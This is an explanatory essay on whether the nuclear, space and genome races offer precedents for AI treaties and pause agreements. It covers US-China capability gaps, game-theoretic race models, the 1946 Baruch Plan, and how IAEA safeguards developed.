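# Nuclear, space and genome races as precedents for AI treaties and pause agreements

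## What are the three races, and what would make one a usable precedent?

A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, are competing to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People who want to slow or govern that competition by agreement often point to three earlier technology races: the nuclear arms race and the space race, both between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the race to sequence the human genome. In each, rivals agreed on something before the race ended.

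The comparison has been part of AI politics for some years. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating a new technology. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Röhrlich, begins with this episode. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that some observers likened Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit in Washington to a Cold War meeting at the height of the nuclear arms race, and that hardly anyone expected a serious accord on AI.

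### The three races

The nuclear arms race began in 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Both countries had tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1955, and long-range missiles followed. The world's stockpile peaked in 1986 at around 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The race slowed without a winner as the Cold War ended and the two governments began to cut their arsenals. The United States and Russia still keep thousands of warheads, and several other states have built nuclear weapons.

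The space race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. A Soviet pilot, Yuri Gagarin, became the first human in space in April 1961, and within weeks President Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing before the end of the decade. American astronauts landed in July 1969. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union dropped its own plans for a crewed landing, and historians usually date the end of the race to July 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

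The genome race was between a public project and a private company. Governments and charities funded the Human Genome Project, which started in 1990 and was carried out by laboratories in six countries. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome by 2001 and sell access to the result. Under pressure from the White House, the two sides announced working drafts together on 26 June 2000, and both published in 2001. The public project released its finished sequence in 2003, two years early, as yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* recounts.

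### Frontier AI in the same terms

The competitors in the nuclear and space races were governments, whereas those in AI are companies. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also building models. China has dozens of developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, which entered the race in June 2026, is a food delivery company. Gul argues that this breadth helps China compete, since it could stay in the race even if one or two of its developers failed. The number of developers also matters for agreements, because two governments that signed a deal on AI would then have to hold many firms to it. A pact among only the best-known laboratories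 would leave out companies that few people had heard of a year earlier.

All of these companies need compute, the chips and processing that train and run AI, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is the United States' clearest advantage. American-led restrictions have kept the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But the advantage has limits. Gul notes that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and a model trained with less compute can catch up within months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous July, on the research group Epoch AI's index of many capability tests. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used less than an eightieth of Grok 4's training compute,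 though its figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

Luong (2026) reported in *Two Loops*, written for a commission of the US Congress, that most Chinese laboratories also publish their models' source code and weights. Anyone may download these open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, and in practice nobody can recall them. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The nuclear race had no equivalent. The closest parallel is the genome race, in which the public side released its results for free as it went along.

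Most estimates put the United States about half a year ahead of China in AI. The usual method is to take a Chinese model's test results and see how long ago an American model first did as well. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and that every model at the frontier was American. In an April 2026 evaluation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) then judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In September, Volz and Metz reported that Western experts generally put the gap at around six months.

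The newest figure is smaller. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights went online in November, reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days. The model scored 46 to 47 on a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. The gap could widen again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projects a lag of up to nine months as export controls take effect and the United States cracks down on distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs.

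A second gap, between open-weight and closed models, is often mistaken for the first because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI measured it at four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, looked only at hacking skill. It found that the leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

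There is some reason to doubt these numbers. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a fitted trend line smooths out noise but hides sudden breaks, and that the estimated gap depends on which line the analyst fits. CAISI compares publicly released models, so its estimate leaves out any that laboratories keep private. Chinese developers are also competing on other kinds of progress, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and a lead in months measures only one kind. Still, none of these estimates comes near the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. American diplomats had time then to propose international control of atomic energy before a rival could build a weapon, while an American negotiator on AI starts with a rival months behind.

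### Treaties, inspection bodies, standards and moratoria

People who talk about "an IAEA for AI" tend to conflate several things. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law. The standard example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It binds only the states that join, and India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Someone must separately check whether the parties to a treaty are complying with it.

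That is a job for a regulatory or inspection body, a standing organisation with a staff, a budget and a mandate. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, so an agency can exist before the treaty that gives it most of its work. Even so, Röhrlich notes, it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority, and President Eisenhower, who proposed the agency in 1953, wanted it not only for safety but also to legitimise nuclear technology and turn public attention from military to peaceful uses of the atom.

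A shared standard is a looser arrangement in which participants adopt a common rule of practice, usually without a treaty, and outsiders may ignore it. In 1996 the Human Genome Project's scientists adopted the Bermuda Agreement, which made the project's data free to everyone within 24 hours. The agreement did not stop Celera from planning, two years later, to charge for access.

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, usually voluntary and often without inspection. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated over a permanent ban, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

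Some people now propose pause agreements for AI that would commit several developers or states to stop or cap frontier development under the same conditions. Such an agreement would be a moratorium if it rested on the companies' word and a treaty if states ratified it. States that wanted to check on one another would probably also need an inspection body. Evidence about one form does not carry over to the others, so we can infer little about an inspected treaty from the collapse of an uninspected halt in 1961, or about a voluntary pause from the IAEA's long life.

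### Four tests for a precedent

Four questions help identify which past agreements are useful precedents for AI. The fact that an agreement exists, or that people remember it fondly, is weak evidence of its usefulness.

1. Did the parties keep the agreement?
2. Did it change the race, or only forbid what nobody wanted to do?
3. What made it possible?
4. Does that cause exist for AI?

Assessing compliance includes asking whether anyone could have detected cheating, because the absence of known violations is little evidence of compliance if nobody could check for them.

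Compliance also means little when the parties gave up nothing they wanted to do. Two states with no plans to mine the Moon can agree never to mine it and comply for decades. To pass the second test, an agreement must have stopped, delayed or redirected something that at least one party would probably have done otherwise. This test can conflict with the first, because the agreements with the best compliance records may be the ones that required the least, while an agreement that some party broke may still have prevented much of what would otherwise have happened.

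In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international organisation would have controlled fissionable raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed, but the NPT was agreed two decades later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one explanation for the difference, from Boudreaux and colleagues. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, whereas by the time of the NPT each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If that is right, the NPT succeeded because of a balance of power and a shared interest, and good drafting had little to do with it. Röhrlich similarly concludes that, across the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons,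 states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones available.

Most comparisons with AI run into trouble on the fourth question. The literature that Hatz reviews repeatedly cites the same differences: AI is software and so hard to monitor, it changes quickly, private firms lead it, and it has had no shock comparable to Hiroshima. Some of these differences are smaller than they first appear. Röhrlich calls it too simple to suppose that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons; several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought stopping it was impossible. Nuclear technology also began without a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and she writes that most crises over proliferation centered on disagreement about where the line lay. A difference between AI and the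 bomb therefore counts against a precedent only if the feature AI lacks helped produce the outcome in the original case.

### Arguing from a handful of cases

Three races are a small sample, and nobody can rerun any of them without its agreements. Hatz cites Toby Ord's warning that history supplies no direct counterfactuals and that complex processes rarely unfold the same way twice. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the attempts at international control in the 1940s and caution that they had only one case and a historical record that may be biased.

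Even for the genome race, which is recent and well documented, it is hard to tell what difference the competition made. The public project finished two years ahead of schedule. Some people credit competition from Celera, but yourgenome reports that others think the project would have finished early and under budget anyway. More documents are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because it is about what would have happened if Venter had never founded Celera. The nuclear case presents the same difficulty, with higher stakes. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Treaties may be part of the reason, along with fear of retaliation and luck, but the record does not show how much each contributed.

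The three races are also not three independent cases. The nuclear and space races involved the same two governments in the same decades, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified ballistic missile. If the two superpowers kept agreements in both fields, the reason may lie in the Cold War rather than in either technology. The selection also favours races that produced agreements. Adding the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which talks on limits failed, would make the record look worse.

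The cases can still be useful. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can help even if the technologies are not closely alike. Hatz says it gives AI policy a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, identifies designs to avoid because they have already failed, and makes drastic proposals respectable enough to discuss. A single case can also refute a claim that something never happens. If hostile powers once let foreign inspectors into their missile bases, nobody can maintain that hostile powers never will. But a single case cannot show how often something happens, so it gives no basis for putting an AI treaty's chance of holding at one in three, or for concluding from one failed moratorium that the next must fail.

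## Is AI development an arms race?

Arguments for and against AI agreements usually start from a theory of why developers hurry. In the arms-race model, each developer speeds up because it fears that a rival will gain a decisive lead. The model assumes that finishing first is worth much more than finishing second, that a developer can go faster by taking less care, and that nobody can force a rival to keep a promise to slow down. In this model, two developers who would both rather go slowly may still race, because each fears being the only one to slow down.

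### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two sides each choose to pause or race. If both make the same choice, each gains 50. If only one races, it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If either side races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that wipes out these gains and makes each side lose 200, even if it paused.

Suppose p is 0.1. A side that races alone then has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 200, which averages out at 70. The same arithmetic gives the other expected payoffs to one side:

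| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side pauses** | 50 | −20 |
| **This side races** | 70 | 25 |

Each side does better by racing whatever the rival does, since it gets 70 instead of 50 if the rival pauses and 25 instead of −20 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 25 each, although each would get 50 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not solve this by itself, because either side can gain 20 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

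At higher risk, racing alone becomes worse than a mutual pause. Its value is 100 − 300p, which drops below the 50 from a mutual pause once p passes 1/6, or about 17%. Above that point, each side would pause if it were sure that the other would. But if its rival races, a side still does better by racing too, because the danger exists either way and pausing would also mean losing the race. Both sides pausing and both sides racing are now stable outcomes, and the problem becomes one of assurance. At p = 0.2, a side should pause only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will, but at p = 0.3 the threshold falls to 47%.

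Detection can deter cheating even when the risk is low. Suppose both sides have agreed to pause at p = 0.1, and that if one catches the other cheating in time, both race. A side that cheats gets 70 if undetected and 25 if caught in time, so cheating yields less on average than the 50 from complying once the chance of timely detection exceeds about 44%. The required chance is 74% at p = 0.05 and only 12% at p = 0.15. Inspections can therefore be less reliable when both sides think a catastrophe is more likely, though how to detect a hidden AI project is a separate problem.

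The example assumes that pausing gives up no benefits, which might be wrong. If faster AI would bring large benefits to everyone, then at low levels of risk two racing sides could do better than two pausing ones, and neither would want an agreement. Game theorists call this a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. Two players who always develop safely get 59 each, and two who never do get 68 each if nothing goes wrong, so mutual caution is better only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

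### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance problem?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, analyses a more general version of this game. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates at the expense of safety, both lose c. A country that holds back against an accelerating rival still finishes first with probability x, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of winning from accelerating, multiplied by the extra value of winning, is greater than the shared loss, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination problem.

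A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, bases the threshold on the ratio between how bad a catastrophe would be and how good winning would be. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make a mutual pause stable; if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. In the post's model, how bad it is to lose does not affect this threshold. On that view, the claim that a country must not lose is a reason to demand more assurance, but it does not mean that a mutual pause must collapse. This result depends on what a pause is assumed to prevent. In the post, nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) while both sides pause. In the RAND model, one country eventually gets AGI even if both hold back, so the value of second place does matter.

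The 2026 paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both states cut safety to the minimum. The paper's justification is that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while a loss of control over AI lies in the future. Much of the dispute over which game-theoretic model fits AI development therefore depends on how much weight leaders give to a catastrophe that would harm them too.

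*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the decisive lead superintelligence might give a country is also a reason not to race for it. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack first. The paper concludes that racing is an assurance problem, or "trust dilemma", in which each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. This argument relies on the strong assumption that governments are rational and well informed about superintelligence.

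One worried government is also not enough to prevent a race. If one side in the worked example believes that p is 0.05, it will race whatever happens. A rival that believes p is 0.3 expects to lose 25 if it races too and 60 if it pauses, so it races as well. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a related case in which the leader wants to pause but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to overtake. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they judge that there is limited room for a moratorium at present. They think this room is growing, citing expert statements and opinion polls, but most of the people who signed those statements or answered those polls do not run governments.

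### How close rivals and better information affect risk

Developers can also choose how careful to be while racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes a level of enmity, e, which is 1 when a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

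If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. Surprisingly, information increases the risk. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities exactly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

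This result matters for inspection, which is meant to reveal what rivals are doing, but it does not hold in every model. *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) points out that a state may give up if it learns it is far behind, which lowers the risk, and may neglect safety if it overestimates its rival. In the paper's model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that any lead, however small, decides it. They also model only spies who report a rival's progress in an unrestricted race, not inspectors who check compliance with a pause.

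Their model also supports one argument for racing. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead over China and then spend part of it on safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that this plan works only if China does not respond as it loses and the American government actually spends the lead on safety. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration.

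*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that a lagging state that is moderately hostile, or too far behind, takes that risk only if it catches up. A very hostile state that is nearly level cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. China is usually described as half a year behind and shut out of the best chips, which is close to the second case. If that description is accurate, measures that keep a rival just behind could be more dangerous than parity.

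Spending on safety can also fail to reduce risk. Stafford and colleagues find that when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages their use, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. An agreement to share safety research, which seems the easiest kind for rivals to reach, might therefore need to include some limit on deployment.

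Nearly all of these models are based on the assumption that speed makes AI more dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on this. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners and that the damage will grow as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which is hard to expect from rivals who each hope to win.

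### Is "arms race" the right name?

Hatz found that many scholars do not consider AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon. Hatz cites Matthijs Maas for this point and lists Paul Scharre among those who find the nuclear comparison too distant. Maas and Scharre both accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

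The objection matters because it changes the payoffs. A country that comes second in a general-purpose technology can often buy it, copy it or download it. Suppose that the leader in the worked example gains 70 instead of 100 and the laggard gains 30 instead of nothing. At p = 0.1, racing alone is then worth 43, less than the 50 from a mutual pause, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem even though the risk is the same. People who expect superintelligence reply that, unlike electricity, this technology will not spread slowly, and that its first owner could dominate everyone else. If they are right, it makes little difference that AI also has other uses, such as writing software and reading X-rays.

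A second objection is that states and companies also race for money and prestige. Eight days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether any space programme promised dramatic results and a chance of beating the Soviet Union. He was looking for a contest that the United States could win in public, and a Moon landing had little direct military use. Hatz reports that Joslyn Barnhart draws on the space race to suggest that prestige may also drive American and Chinese competition over AI. The genome race was partly commercial too, because Celera, one of the competitors, was a private company.

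The terms an agreement needs depend on why the parties are competing. A government that wants prestige gains little from a secret success, so its rival has less reason to fear hidden projects. Companies that want customers may accept a costly rule if it binds their competitors too, and a national government can impose one without a treaty. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. If so, American law could slow much of it. But a government may value the same work for profit, prestige and military power at once, and the terms would then probably depend on whichever motive makes its rivals most suspicious.

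The third objection is that talk of a race can create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the race narrative as a risk separate from any actual race. The assurance problem explains how talk could start a race. Two sides that would both prefer to pause will race if each believes the other is racing, and speeches about winning are evidence for that belief. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the collection with Kreps and Brundage, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

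Some of the people who promote the arms-race narrative also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies pressing the China argument in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies use the argument against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's claim that America will beat China by outracing it in innovation, without European-style rules. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A self-interested claim can still be true, so lobbying alone does not show whether China is racing.

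### What leaders said in 2026

The best reply to these objections is that powerful people say they are in a race and seem to act on it. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

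Other company leaders acknowledged the competitive pressure while arguing for restraint. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". His warning is close to a statement of the arms-race model, although he would like to avoid such a race. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

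Xi Jinping, by contrast, said at the Washington summit in September that the two countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control and serves the well-being of the people". Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not, at least in public, talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions.

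On the other side, Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium point to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A country that is behind also has an obvious reason to recommend restraint to the country ahead, so Xi's words could reflect a sincere wish for limits, a wish to catch up, or both. The American statements are better evidence of a race because they commit the speakers to one in front of voters and investors, but they are still mostly evidence of American beliefs.

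### Racing against a misjudged rival

American leaders have mistakenly believed before that a rival was close. In 1939 refugee physicists feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, would build an atomic bomb. Their warnings helped start the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. In 1942, the year the project began in earnest, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. German physicists never built a working reactor.

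The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable at the start, since nobody in Washington knew what German laboratories were doing and being wrong could have been disastrous. But the Manhattan Project continued after the fear went away. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project after learning that the Germans had given up, but his colleagues carried on and tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Some of them had also worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that the chance was small.

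The "missile gap" was a misjudgement of numbers. After Sputnik, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, American analysts had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think about four were operational, fewer than America had.

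Better information did not end the missile race either. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union began a build-up that overtook the American total around 1970. By the time satellites corrected the American overestimate, the missile programmes already had budgets, contractors and military plans behind them, and the Soviet Union, which really was behind, had reason to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that overestimating a rival can raise the risk, but these two cases suggest that correcting the estimate late may not lower it again.

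American analysts know more about Chinese AI than their predecessors knew about German physics or Soviet missiles, because they can test many of the models themselves. But benchmarks cannot show whether the Chinese government intends to reach superintelligence first. If the United States is misjudging its rival again, it is more likely to be wrong about what China wants than about how good its published models are.

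## How did nuclear programmes come under international inspection?

The first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control went far beyond inspection, and it failed within a year. Inspection developed later, in stages, through an export programme, a small agency and a treaty. The IAEA's inspectors have never had authority over the weapons programmes of the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries in the nuclear arms race.

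### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. The consultants who wrote its report, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone was too weak, because a government that owned uranium mines and plants could obey the rules for years and then build bombs quickly (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

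The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which appeared in March, therefore proposed giving the dangerous work to a UN Atomic Development Authority instead of governments. The authority would own every uranium mine, refinery and plant that made bomb material. States could still run power stations, which the authority would license and inspect. The authority would also do its own research, on weapons as well as reactors, so that its staff would know enough to recognise new threats, according to a history of the plan by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

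The consultants also planned for the possibility that the authority would collapse. The authority would spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that if governments ever seized the plants on their soil, none would begin the new arms race far ahead.

One part of the plan relied on bad science. The authority would supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope meant to make it hard to use in a bomb. This would have improved what arms-control specialists call distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a permitted use of a technology from a forbidden one. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and several scientists soon pointed out that denaturing does not work as the consultants hoped.

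President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
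|---|---|---|---|
| **International body** | Owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants | Owns or manages dangerous plants; licenses or inspects the rest, including private mines | Two UN committees, one to exchange information and one to oversee compliance |
| **Sequence** | The authority opens, then the United States hands over its facilities in stages | A survey of Soviet resources comes first and American disarmament last | States destroy all atomic weapons within three months |
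| **Penalties** | None set out | Swift and certain punishment, possibly atomic attack | Whatever each state's own law provides |
| **Security Council veto** | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The most serious of these disputes was over the order of inspection and disarmament. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's proposed order was just as lopsided, since the Americans would have destroyed their arsenal before anyone had inspected a Soviet laboratory.

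Baruch cared most about stopping permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the punishment of a violator. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this didn't matter, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the UN's voting rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto in such cases was essential, which made it hard for him to give up that demand in negotiations.

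The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. International control could not work without Soviet participation. Negotiations continued until the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, according to the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why Moscow refused

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND blame the failure of Baruch's plan on its terms, which they think Moscow saw as a bid for permanent American dominance. Hatz reports their conclusion that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This reading leaves some hope that better terms could succeed, since Baruch made the terms harsher than Oppenheimer's group had, and the United States never offered Stalin the group's original version.

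Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and think better drafting would not have prevented it. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb. He expected to catch up, did not seem to fear an arms race, and would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

Support in Washington was also shallow. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last, partly because they despised Soviet industry, which Groves compared to an oxcart. As late as 1949, an American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date of a Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

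Zaidi and Dafoe also describe an obstacle that goodwill could not have removed. Monitoring thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would have shown a nuclear-armed rival where Soviet industry was and how weak it was. Inspections that give one side more reassurance can therefore put the other in more danger.

Zaidi and Dafoe's account of 1946 is more convincing, although they warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. If unfair terms had been the only problem, Gromyko could have asked for a survey of both countries' resources or an earlier American handover. Instead, he asked for immediate American disarmament with almost no enforcement. That might have been an opening position, but Stalin's nuclear programme was already under way. Boudreaux and colleagues better explain why the superpowers later agreed on the NPT. Even Zaidi and Dafoe list military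 parity among the few changes that might have made control possible in the 1940s.

### From Atoms for Peace to the NPT

By late 1953 the United States no longer had a monopoly on nuclear weapons to give up. That December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The IAEA opened four years later to both promote and control nuclear technology, a dual mission that Law and Ho discuss as a possible model for AI.

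The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspection powers were limited. Inspectors could visit only the plants and material named in a particular agreement, usually one that an exporter had insisted on. A country could run an inspected reactor alongside an uninspected one. The Soviet Union at first opposed even these limited inspections and began to support them only in the early 1960s.

Meanwhile, the promotion half of the mission was going well. The United States shared reactors and training abroad to win friends, but many countries planned plants that could also make bomb material. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a grant programme on nuclear weapons, writes in Asterisk that a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued a bomb from the 1950s, including Sweden, Canada and Australia. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s.

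The superpowers disliked this prospect equally, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The NPT took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state and may keep its weapons, but must not help others get them. Every other member must renounce the bomb and accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

In exchange, the states that gave up the bomb got a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers also promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but with no deadline. The treaty's withdrawal clause lets a party leave if it gives three months' notice and states the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests.

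The NPT makes inspection compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have voluntarily offered some civilian plants for IAEA inspection, but their weapons work is exempt. Washington and Moscow dealt with their arsenals in separate agreements, and by Robichaud's count they still had a total of 57,000 warheads when the Cold War ended. The NPT is therefore good evidence that states outside a race will accept inspection, especially when the two leading countries want them to, but not that the countries in the race will accept it themselves.

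### How safeguards work

Nuclear inspection is feasible because the hardest part of making a bomb is getting the material, according to a 2019 book by Rosenthal and Stern, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. A weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share, usually to around 90%. Both kinds of plant are costly and hard to build. The IAEA's safeguards therefore focus on nuclear material, using accounting, inspection and monitoring to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

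A state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and hands over the design of each plant. Inspectors then check each plant against its design, looking for anything, such as an extra pipe, that would let someone remove material undetected.

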